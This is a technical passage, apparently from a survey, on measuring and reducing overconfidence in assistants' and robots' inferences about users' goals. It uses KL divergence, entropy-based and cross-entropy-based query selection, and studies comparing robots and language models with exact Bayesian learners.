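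Its task is harder in another respect, because a king in view is certainly there, but a user's reaction is unreliable evidence. Suppose the assistant gives sorting a probability of 0.90 and assumes that every disappointed user will complain, so it predicts complaints from 10% of users. In fact 40% are disappointed, but only one in four of them complains. The complaint rate is then exactly 10%, and the overconfident belief appears correct. An assistant with the accurate belief of 0.60 and the same assumption would predict 40% and appear badly wrong. Comparing predictions with reactions therefore tests the belief about goals together with the assumption about how users respond. Using users' later corrections as data raises the same problem.

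### What a partial view conceals

Even perfectly reliable reactions can conceal error. Suppose users always say truthfully whether they wanted their files sorted, but nothing more. The assistant's belief gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10, and the true shares are 0.60 and 0.40. The KL divergence between the two is

0.60 ln (0.60 / 0.90) + 0.40 ln (0.40 / 0.10) = 0.311

The full divergence over the four goals is 0.421, so this view captures about three quarters of the error. The rest comes from users who say "no". Among them, the true shares of deleting duplicates, deleting old files and moving the files are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, while the assistant's belief implies 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The divergence between these is 0.275, and since 40% of users say "no", it adds the remaining 0.110.

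The same split works for any observation r that depends only on the goal:

KL over goals = KL over observations + Σ p(r) × KL over goals among users who produce r

No term on the right can be negative, so the divergence over observations cannot exceed the divergence over goals. Murphy derives this limit for the king's square from the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory. How much of the divergence over goals the evaluator can detect depends heavily on what the evaluator learns.

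| What the evaluator learns about each user | Visible KL divergence | Share of the full error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted duplicates deleted (B) | 0.008 | 2% |
| Whether they wanted anything deleted (B or C) | 0.071 | 17% |
| Whether they wanted the files moved (D) | 0.298 | 71% |
| Whether they wanted the files sorted (A) | 0.311 | 74% |
| Their exact goal | 0.421 | 100% |

Each of the first four rows gives the answer to one yes-or-no question, but the question that exposes the most error exposes almost forty times as much as the one that exposes the least.

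An assistant can also pass a test of this kind and still be wrong. Any belief that gives sorting 0.60 has a visible divergence of zero on the question about sorting, however it divides the other 0.40. The assistant described earlier that gave 0.60 to sorting, 0.38 to deleting duplicates and 0.01 to each of the other goals would pass, although its full divergence is 0.773, nearly twice that of the original overconfident assistant. Training has the same limit. Murphy points out that a player who learned only from what it saw could learn the right probabilities for its observations and still have the wrong ones for the king's location.

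The inequality applies to KL divergence but not to the overconfidence gap, which is usually all an evaluator can estimate. The softened belief in the previous section has a gap of zero over the four goals. If the evaluator learns only whether each user wanted the files moved, the gap is about 0.17, because the belief assigns that goal a probability of 0.116 and 20% of users have it. A gap in a partial view is still evidence of miscalibration, since an accurate belief would have no gap in any view, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the belief is accurate.

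### Choosing what to ask

An assistant can get more evidence about a user's goal by asking questions. The usual method is to choose the question expected to leave the assistant's belief with the lowest entropy. Some of Murphy's players choose their moves this way. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes an equivalent method as the state of the art for learning what a person values from their answers to a series of queries. It also cites work showing that low entropy may be the wrong target when the questions serve another final purpose.

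The method predicts answers from the assistant's current belief, so an overconfident assistant undervalues its questions. If it assigns 0.90 probability to sorting, it expects 0.325 nats of information from asking "Do you want the files sorted?" Under the true shares, the expected information is 0.673 nats, about twice as much. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) addresses this dependence with a variant that doesn't assume a single fixed starting belief.

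Choosing queries to minimise entropy can also entrench a wrong belief, as Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015) describe in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*. In one of their examples, a program chooses where to measure a curve in order to decide which of two statistical models generated it. The first two measurements happen to favour the wrong model, whose probability reaches about 90%. The entropy method then recommends measuring very close to the first two points, where the result is unlikely to challenge that belief.

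They propose choosing the query with the highest expected cross-entropy between the old belief and the new one. The procedure, put in terms of users' goals, is as follows:

1. For each possible question, use the current belief to calculate the probability of each answer.
2. For each answer, work out the new belief by Bayes' rule.
3. Calculate −Σ old(g) ln new(g) for each answer, and average these values using the probabilities from step 1.
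4. Ask the question with the highest average, update the belief on the actual answer and start again.

Suppose there are only two possible goals and the assistant assigns one of them a probability of 0.90. The table shows the value of different results of a question under each of the two methods.

| New probability of the favoured goal | Entropy of new belief (lower is better) | Cross-entropy of old and new beliefs (higher is better) |
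|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.346 |
| 0.90 (no change) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 2.083 |

A result that confirms the belief scores highest under entropy, and a complete reversal scores no higher than learning nothing. Under cross-entropy, the reversal scores highest by far. The two methods are still closely related. Minimising expected entropy is the same as maximising the expected KL(new, old), and Kulick and colleagues propose maximising KL(old, new) instead.

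The methods were tested in a simulation where an agent explored three pieces of furniture to find out which joints lock which others, such as a key that locks a drawer. The agent started with a probability of 0.7 that any given joint moves independently, which is reasonable for most household objects but wrong for the locked ones. Over 50 runs of each method, the entropy method correctly classified only the three independent joints, which the starting belief already favoured. Random exploration slowly discovered other dependencies, and only the cross-entropy method reduced entropy substantially. Random exploration produced higher entropy than the entropy method because the agent had to become less certain before it could learn. An evaluator who treated low entropy as success would therefore have ranked the entropy method above random exploration, even though the entropy method had learned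 nothing.

In another test, the agent had 50 queries to identify which of seven models had generated some artificial data. Cross-entropy again performed best over 100 runs, with the entropy method second. But progress was measured by the entropy of the agent's belief, which would also be low if the agent were confident in the wrong model. On real data from medical scans, where none of the candidate models was the true one, neither method settled quickly on an answer. An assistant could have the same difficulty if its list of candidate goals doesn't include the user's.

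### Later tests with robots

*Opening a Lockbox through Physical Exploration*, by Baum, Bernstein and colleagues, tested the methods on mechanical puzzles whose joints lock one another. This later study shares two authors with the original. The team ran 1,200 simulated trials of 30 actions each and a smaller number on real robots. The entropy method worked when the robot started with a uniform belief but failed when it started with a misleading one that put a probability of 0.7 on independence. The cross-entropy method worked with both. A variant that looked two steps ahead but assumed the second action would be random handled the misleading belief but got stuck with the uniform one.

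The entropy method may have failed partly because of how Baum and colleagues applied it. Their formula compares the entropy that would remain for each joint after the robot tries it, rather than the reduction in entropy, so the robot can repeatedly choose a joint it already understands. With exact Bayesian updating, a question never raises entropy on average under the belief's own predictions. A method that compared reductions would therefore not rank a useless question above an informative one, though it could still rank the wrong informative question first.

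A separate group, Hausman, Niekum and colleagues, provides some support in *Active Articulation Model Estimation through Interactive Perception*. They had a robot work out how objects such as cabinet doors move. They compared minimising entropy with maximising the KL divergence from the current belief to the expected new one, and concluded that the intuition behind the entropy method is wrong in many situations. Their alternative averages the possible new beliefs before measuring the divergence, so it is similar but not identical to Kulick and colleagues' method.

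Much of the trouble comes from judging each question by its immediate effect. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation*, trained a robot to open doors and drawers and rewarded each reduction in the entropy of its belief about the joint. Ignoring any discount for delay, these rewards add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so a temporary rise in doubt carries no penalty if the robot ends up more certain. On objects designed to be misleading, such as a drawer front that swings open like a door, the robot succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best previous method. The methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it does show that a robot rewarded for lowering entropy can still revise its first impression.

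The tests of the cross-entropy method involve curves, scans and mechanical joints, so they don't show how useful it is for questions about users' goals. Applying it to goals would also require allowing for unreliable answers. If a plain "no" reduces the probability that the user's goal is sorting to exactly zero, the cross-entropy between the old and new beliefs is infinite. Every question that might rule out a goal would then receive the same infinite score, so the assistant would have no basis for choosing between them.

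## Simulated robots and game partners with a known goal

An experimenter who programs a simulated person decides what that person wants, so the true goal is known. Robotics researchers often work this way, because a robot that helps someone usually has to infer the goal from what the person does. Their studies show that a robot can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be overconfident if it is wrong about what the person could have done instead.

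### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The inference starts from a list of candidate goals. Each goal g has a reward function, r(x; g), which scores every behaviour x by how well it serves that goal. A choice model then gives the probability that a person with the goal would behave in a particular way. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people tend to pick what serves them best but sometimes don't:

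P(x | g) = exp[β r(x; g)] / Σ exp[β r(x′; g)]

The sum runs over everything the person could have done, called the choice set. β measures how rational the person is and is unrelated to the exponent used earlier to sharpen a belief. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. After seeing x, the robot multiplies its earlier probability for each goal by P(x | g) and rescales the results to sum to one.

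*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants the cup upright but controls the arm so badly that they always spill at least 75% of the coffee. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of these people want to keep the coffee and half want to pour it away. The reward is the share kept for the first group and the share spilled for the second. Each person can spill either 75% or 100%, and β is 5.

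One person spills 75%. The likelihood of spilling that much is 0.78 if they wanted the cup upright and 0.22 if they wanted it emptied, so the correct belief in "upright" is 0.78. The table shows what a robot would believe under other assumptions, with options in steps of 25 percentage points. Cross-entropy is the average over everyone who spills 75%.

| Spills the robot thinks possible | Assumed β | Belief in "upright" | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Overconfidence gap |
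|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 100% (correct) | 5 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 75% only | 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50% to 100% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 25% to 100% | 5 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| 0% to 100% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.02 | 1.75 |
| 75% and 100% | 20 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

If a robot's model assumes the person could have carried the cup perfectly, the robot treats the spill as deliberate and gives "pour it away" a probability of 0.92. If the model includes the person's real options but overestimates their rationality, the robot favours the right goal but gives it a probability of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.78, because it treats a modest preference for one option as near proof.

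Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't always make the robot nearly certain, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to add blocks to a two-block tower. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the all-side shape a probability of 0.25 and the person places a block at the side. The probability can rise to at most 0.40, however rational the robot assumes the person to be, because someone building the other shape might have made the same move. The robot then puts a block on top, which is wrong if the person wanted the all-side shape.

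That belief need not be overconfident. If a quarter of people want the all-side shape, 0.40 is the accurate probability, and the person with the rarer goal still can't correct the robot in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose moves to signal their goals. The robot then treats a side block as a signal for the all-side shape, and its probability for that shape approaches 1 as the rationality it assumes in people increases. They argue that this makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate. But it could make calibration worse, because if people aren't trying to signal their goals, the accurate probability is still 0.40 while the robot's is close to 1.

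### Comparing a robot with an ideal learner

Jonnavittula and Losey measure overconfidence by comparing the robot with an ideal learner, which performs the same Bayesian update but is given the person's real choice set. They define risk as the entropy of the robot's belief minus that of the ideal learner's. Negative risk means the robot is overconfident, and positive risk means it is too cautious. In the coffee example, the ideal learner's entropy is 0.53, so the robot that imagines all five options has a risk of −0.26.

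Their main proposition is that a robot becomes overconfident if it overestimates a person's capabilities and too cautious if it underestimates them. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best available option, so a demonstration has a likelihood of 1 under a candidate reward if nothing in the choice set scores higher, and 0 if something does. The overestimating robot adds options the person doesn't have, which can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse, so it rules out at least as many rewards as the ideal learner. The underestimating robot leaves out options the person does have, so it rules out at most as many.

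The same reasoning explains the worst cases. A robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward, because the demonstration may look like the best way to achieve something else. A robot that underestimates them may treat the demonstration as the only option and learn nothing, because an only option is the best one under every reward.

The proof also needs the robot to start by giving the rewards equal probabilities. Ruling out rewards then lowers entropy, but otherwise it can raise entropy. For example, the downloads belief from earlier has an entropy of 0.428. If evidence rules out sorting, the other three goals have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and entropy rises to 1.030. The proposition can also fail when people are only roughly rational. In the coffee example, adding an imaginary 50% spill raises entropy from 0.53 to 0.69.

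Comparing entropies can also miss a serious error, as the earlier example of swapped probabilities showed. The robot that imagines spills of 25% to 100% has a risk of zero but an overconfidence gap of 0.69. The robot that thinks 75% was the only option has a gap of zero, and only a comparison with the ideal learner reveals that it missed something it could have learned.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the proposition on simulated people who were not perfectly rational and had handicaps. Some could see lava only when near it, some reacted slowly while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and some had to guide three cars while steering one at a time. A robot that assumed people could give any demonstration ended up with less entropy in its beliefs than the ideal learner, while robots that considered only a few alternatives ended up with more.

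Their recommended method builds a small choice set from the demonstration itself, either by adding noise to the person's movements or by looking for similar movements that need fewer or steadier joystick inputs. A robot can't wait for people to reveal their options, because someone who is teaching avoids the bad ones. With two options and a β of 5, they calculate that 50 demonstrations have at most a 29% chance of including the worse one.

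They also had ten students teach a real robot arm three tasks that its controls made impossible to demonstrate properly. Their method estimated the intended reward more accurately than two alternatives, including the one that assumes any demonstration is possible. The study with students measured errors in the estimated reward and in the robot's behaviour but did not measure entropy, so the direct evidence about overconfidence comes from the simulated people.

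### When the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) had already compared entropies in this way, and its results point in the opposite direction. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

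In the main experiment, simulated people crossed four grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from their own choice set. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with that choice set and once with a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors into five classes, with 24 comparisons in each. They measured entropy change by subtracting the entropy of the belief inferred with the wrong choice set from that of the belief inferred with the correct one, so a positive value means overconfidence. They also measured regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the wrong belief instead of the correctly inferred one. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to lead to better behaviour.

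| Class | Robot's set compared with the person's | Who has the best route? | Entropy change | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Both | Mean +0.256 (overconfident) | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Both | Mean −0.256 (underconfident) | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different | Both | Median positive | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | Robot's set only | Median negative | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different | Robot's set only | No clear direction | 2.059 |

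The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the two choice sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same route from either set, and both orders are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The same argument applies to entropy change.

In these experiments, the robot tended to be underconfident when the choice set it assumed was too large. This doesn't contradict Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, because Freedman and colleagues' robot assumed that people choose noisily. Under that assumption, an extra option can raise entropy, as the coffee example shows. Jonnavittula and Losey cite the study but don't discuss the difference. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a belief is overconfident or underconfident from the size of the assumed choice set alone.

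The practical advice also conflicts. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, mainly because this makes class B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest a small one because they consider people who can't perform the best behaviour at all. For such people, a choice set that is too large falls into class B2, where mean regret was 0.228, compared with 0.04 for the too-small sets in class A1. This favours the small set, but regret varied so much within each class that 24 comparisons aren't enough to establish the difference.

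Entropy change and regret can differ because entropy measures only how concentrated the robot's belief is, while regret depends on what the robot does with that belief. Median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's best route often stayed the same even though its confidence had changed. In B3, entropy changed in no consistent direction, but regret was sometimes very large, reaching 24.7 in one case. The largest errors arose when the person's route was the worst in the robot's choice set. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set otherwise contained only shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route with more lava.

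An underconfident belief can still be harmful, because it may give most of its probability to the wrong goals. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The entropy change was −0.614, which indicates underconfidence, but the robot learned a very inaccurate belief and had a regret of 0.666.

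### Predicting a house in Minecraft

Comparison with an ideal learner requires a problem small enough for exact calculation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger problem, a game based on Minecraft in which an assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are over 10^400 possible houses, while earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

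Because no program could update that many probabilities one by one, the assistant uses a neural network that takes the history of both players' actions as input. For every position in the grid, the network outputs a probability for each of ten block types, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues trained this goal predictor on log loss, the surprisal of the true house, which rewards low cross-entropy. The assistant plans by simulating sequences of actions and using the predicted blocks to estimate their value.

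The goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to discourage it from changing its predictions too quickly. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the predictor's current prediction and the one it made when the game was played. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18.1% of the house instead of 25.2%, and the simulated person needed 167 actions instead of 154. Both percentages have a margin of error of about five points, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

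A low training loss doesn't guarantee that the goal predictor is calibrated on new houses, and the penalty pulls its predictions towards its earlier ones whether or not those were calibrated. The published comparisons, including the tests that remove parts of the method, report how much the players built and how many actions the person took, but they don't compare the predictor's probabilities with the blocks in the actual houses. Since the plan of every test house is available, an evaluator could calculate the predictor's entropy and cross-entropy at each step of a game.

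Such an evaluation would have to cover more than single blocks. Suppose a roof has two blocks, and half of all houses have two wooden blocks and the other half two stone blocks. A predictor that gives wood and stone 0.50 at each position is calibrated for each block. But multiplying these probabilities to get a belief about the whole roof puts half of the probability on mixed roofs, which never occur. The gap between entropy and cross-entropy is zero even for whole roofs, because both are 1.386 nats, twice the 0.693 for the best possible belief.

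Laidlaw and colleagues did measure cross-entropy for the models of human behaviour that stand in for people during training. Each model is given the goal and predicts the person's next action, as the choice model does in a Bayesian update. The researchers compared the predictions of eight models with the recorded actions of five people. The table shows four of the models and how much of a house each built alone.

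| Human model | How it works | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learns to earn reward | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | Learns to earn reward, with planning | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% |
| Combined imitation | Copies people who played alone and with an assistant | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 71% |
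| Combined piKL | Adds planning to the imitation model | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | | | | 25% | 95% |

The PPO model, named after its training algorithm, approximates the Boltzmann-rational person described above. The game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so the entropy of any belief about the next action is at most about 10 nats. If the reported figures are in nats, as is usual for this kind of training, the PPO model's cross-entropy exceeds its entropy by at least about 2 nats. The model is therefore badly overconfident about what people will do, and a uniform guess would predict their actions better.

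The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose the piKL model, which was nearly as accurate and built at about the pace of real people. Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst when tested with human models they hadn't trained with. An unrealistic model of people led to worse help, but the experiment doesn't show whether overconfidence about the house was the reason.

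In a test with real players, sixteen participants each built a house under four conditions. The final assistant reduced the number of building actions they needed, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such an expert. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two. The assistant could therefore revise a mistaken prediction, but a predictor can revise its probabilities in the right direction and still make them too extreme.

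### Robots that act on their own entropy

Two recent robot systems use the entropy of their beliefs to decide how to behave. Neither compares that entropy with an ideal learner's, as the 2020 studies did, so both treat a confident belief as if it were correct.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built a system that shares control of a robot arm with a remote operator. It infers which of six items the operator wants from their gaze and from the direction of movement. It then divides the entropy of its belief by the maximum possible, which gives a number Ĥ between 0 and 1. Apart from a term for the arm's orientation, the system minimises

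Ĥ × (distance from the operator's command) + (1 − Ĥ) × (distance from the items, weighted by belief)

The operator is in control when Ĥ is near 1, and the robot takes over as Ĥ approaches 0. In the downloads example, the assistant's belief has an Ĥ of 0.31, while the true shares have an Ĥ of 0.78. Under this rule, the overconfident assistant would give its own guess a weight of 0.69, about three times the 0.22 that an accurate belief would justify.

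Twenty participants used the system to pick items in a set order. They took 4.40 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds for two earlier methods. The faster of those methods was given the target in advance but helped only when the arm was close to it, so the system's advantage may come more from helping early than from using entropy. The system reached 90% confidence in an item after 2.60 seconds on average. The researchers had told participants which items to pick, so they could have checked how often the item that reached 90% confidence was the right one, but they report no such result.

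This is worth checking because the system treats each new reading of gaze and movement as independent evidence. If ten readings of a single glance each favour one item over another by 1.5 to 1, together they raise the odds to about 58 to 1. The update includes a smoothing step that reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that asks a question when its entropy, again as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds a threshold reflecting how disruptive an interruption would be. The threshold jumps after each question and then gradually falls. As with the rule described earlier for assistants, overconfidence makes a question less likely.

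Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials, each with one of 30 recipes as the hidden goal. When the robot asked no questions, it caused an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps and its top guess was correct 57.5% of the time. When it asked an average of about two questions per trial, unnecessary steps fell to 4.10 and accuracy rose to 75.2%. A larger language model lowered the steps to 3.12 and raised accuracy to 78.9%. They also report that when the robot asked questions, its last wrong guess came within the first 6–7% of the interaction. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, since a robot that made no later mistakes would be right at least 93% of the time. The reduction in unnecessary steps is therefore safer evidence that questions helped. It doesn't show that the robot asked at the right times, because the study didn't test whether the robot's probabilities were calibrated.

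### What artificial people leave untested

When the goal is known, researchers can change one assumption, such as the choice set, and calculate exactly how the inferred belief changes. This shows that a wrong model of people can cause overconfidence, but not how often it does in practice. The frequency depends on how real people choose, and simulated people are usually simpler. The simulated people in the cooking trials made no mistakes and never changed their goal.

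The experimenter also decides how common each goal is, and calibration depends on that choice. In the coffee example, half of the people want to pour the coffee away, so a belief of 0.78 in "upright" is correct. If only 5% of real users wanted to pour it away, the correct belief after the same spill would be 0.985. A robot calibrated in the simulation would be underconfident with those users.

Studies with real participants solve only part of this problem, because the researchers usually assign the goal. The Minecraft players could see a plan of the house, and the people steering the robot arm knew which item came next. Someone given exact instructions has no chance to be vague about what they want or to change their mind halfway through. Ghose and colleagues let people choose their own dish, state a loose preference such as "something quick" and name the recipe at the end, but ran only three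 such trials.

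## Language models compared with exact Bayesian inference

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an ideal learner on a flight-booking task small enough for exact calculation. The standard for comparison is the reference posterior, the belief that exact Bayesian inference produces from the same evidence under stated assumptions about users.

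### The flight task

In each of five rounds, a simulated user and an assistant see three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The assistant recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight they prefer. The user's preferences are hidden from the assistant and stay the same in every round. Each user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The user multiplies each weight by the feature's value on a scale from 0 to 1, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, all equally common, after excluding the one with no preferences.

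The Bayesian assistant starts by giving each set of preferences a probability of 1/624, so its entropy is ln 624, or 6.44 nats. After each choice, it drops every set that would have led to a different choice and rescales the rest. If a user picks the cheapest of three otherwise identical flights, that rules out the 250 sets with a positive weight on price and leaves 374, which lowers the entropy to 5.92 nats. To make a recommendation, the assistant averages the weights across the remaining sets and picks the flight that scores highest with those averages.

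The reference posterior is calibrated because the prior matches how common each kind of user is and the assumed choice rule matches how users choose. It can therefore replace the true shares in the earlier formula for the overconfidence gap. An evaluator can then calculate a language model's expected gap for a single conversation without knowing what that user wanted.

Some of the 624 goals are impossible to tell apart. For example, a user with a weight of −1 on every feature always makes the same choices as one with −0.5 on every feature. There are 80 such pairs, and even a perfect learner has a surprisal of at least ln 2 (0.693 nats) for users whose goal is in one of them. An evaluator who cares only about recommendations should treat each pair as a single goal.

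After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights, without feedback. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
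| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three percentage points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Gemma 2 9B was still at 37% after 30 rounds, and prompting it to reason step by step made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

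### Asking a model for its belief

A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from a failure to apply a correct one. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues also elicited the models' beliefs. The simulated user asked, for example, "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the tokens 1 to 5 and rescaled them to sum to one. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose token probabilities were not available, they asked for the five probabilities directly. Multiplying the distributions for the four features gives a probability for each complete set of preferences.

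This procedure can distort the belief. Rescaling discards any probability the model gave to other tokens, so a model that put only a tenth of its probability on the five digits can appear as confident as one that put all of it there. Multiplying the separate distributions treats the preferences as independent, so the result can't represent links between them. For example, if a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, either preference could explain the choice, and evidence against one should raise the probability of the other. Accuracy can also depend on how the probabilities are obtained. For Gemma 2 9B, recommendations were right 48% of the time when derived from token probabilities and 41% when derived from probabilities the model wrote out.

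The researchers derived these recommendations by putting the elicited belief into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. The recommendations were right 48% of the time, well above the 37% Gemma achieved when it recommended flights itself. When the researchers described the reference posterior to Gemma in words, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Much of Gemma's poor performance therefore came from failing to use information it had about the user.

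This kind of accuracy doesn't reveal overconfidence, because the decision rule uses only the average of each weight. For example, a belief that puts all its probability on a price weight of −0.5 has the same average as one split evenly between −1 and 0. The two beliefs produce the same recommendations, but their entropies are 0 and 0.693 nats. If users were split evenly between −1 and 0, the first belief would have an infinite overconfidence gap and the second a gap of zero.

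Qiu and colleagues came closer to measuring overconfidence by calculating how much each set of flights reduced the surprisal of the user's true preferences. For untuned Gemma, this reduction was only weakly related to the Bayesian assistant's. In one example, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that contradicted the user's earlier choices. But the gap depends on whether the remaining surprisal exceeds the belief's entropy, and a change in surprisal doesn't show that.

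For most features, Gemma's belief before any interaction put a high probability on the user having no preference. Only about 20% of the simulated users have no preference about a given feature, so the belief is overconfident for this population. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt doesn't state that users who like expensive flights are as common as users who like cheap ones.

### What training changed

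The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 simulated conversations. In one version of the training, called Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the Bayesian assistant and included its mistakes. In the other, they came from an oracle that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table shows the results after five rounds.

| Model | Training | Own recommendation correct | Correct when derived from elicited belief | Agreement between the two |
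|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| | Oracle | 61% | 64% | 76% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| | Oracle | 62% | 66% | 77% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| | Oracle | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 36% | 35% |

Bayesian teaching worked better for every model, even though its examples contained wrong answers. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit. Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with wrong ones. The Bayesian assistant bases every guess on what the user has shown so far. An oracle's early answers depend on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model can't learn from them how to reason from the evidence.

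For Gemma and Llama, learning to recommend flights also improved the beliefs they gave when asked, although the training never asked for beliefs. For Qwen, Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of its recommendations by 31 percentage points, but the accuracy derived from its elicited beliefs rose by only 2 points. Elicited beliefs alone can therefore understate what a model has learned about its users.

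### Choices, probabilities and beliefs inside the model

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. They compared each model's recommended flight, its probabilities for all three flights, and its belief about the user's preferences with those of the Bayesian assistant. Their main results are for Gemma in the fifth round, when it has seen four of the user's choices.

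The model trained with Bayesian teaching recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model and near chance for the untuned model.

The researchers compared the model's token probabilities for "1", "2" and "3" with the assistant's probabilities, which they computed as a softmax of the flights' expected scores. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula from the previous section, in which a higher β favours the best option more strongly. Both trained models put much more probability on their top option than the assistant did at β = 1, so the researchers chose the value that fitted the models best, β = 4. When a model's recommendation matched the assistant's, the KL divergence at β = 4 was 0.10 for Bayesian teaching and 0.26 for oracle training. Because the researchers chose β to fit the models, these figures mostly leave out the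 overall difference in sharpness and measure how well the models' probabilities follow the assistant's from case to case.

The model with Bayesian teaching also tracked the assistant's uncertainty better than the oracle-trained model did. The correlation between its entropy and the assistant's was 0.61, compared with 0.30. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the third. The oracle-trained model gave 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were further from what the evidence supported.

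The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the Bayesian assistant's belief from a language model's internal activations. For each feature, they measured the KL divergence between the decoded belief and the Bayesian assistant's belief. After four observed choices, the average divergence was 0.25 for Bayesian teaching and 0.40 for oracle training. A uniform belief would have had a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

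Of the two training methods, the one that produced better recommendations therefore also produced better beliefs. The connection was much weaker within a model, where the accuracy of the decoded belief in a conversation did not predict how close the model's flight probabilities were to the assistant's. This might mean that the model does not use the belief, or it could be because some sets of flights are hard to choose between even with an accurate belief.

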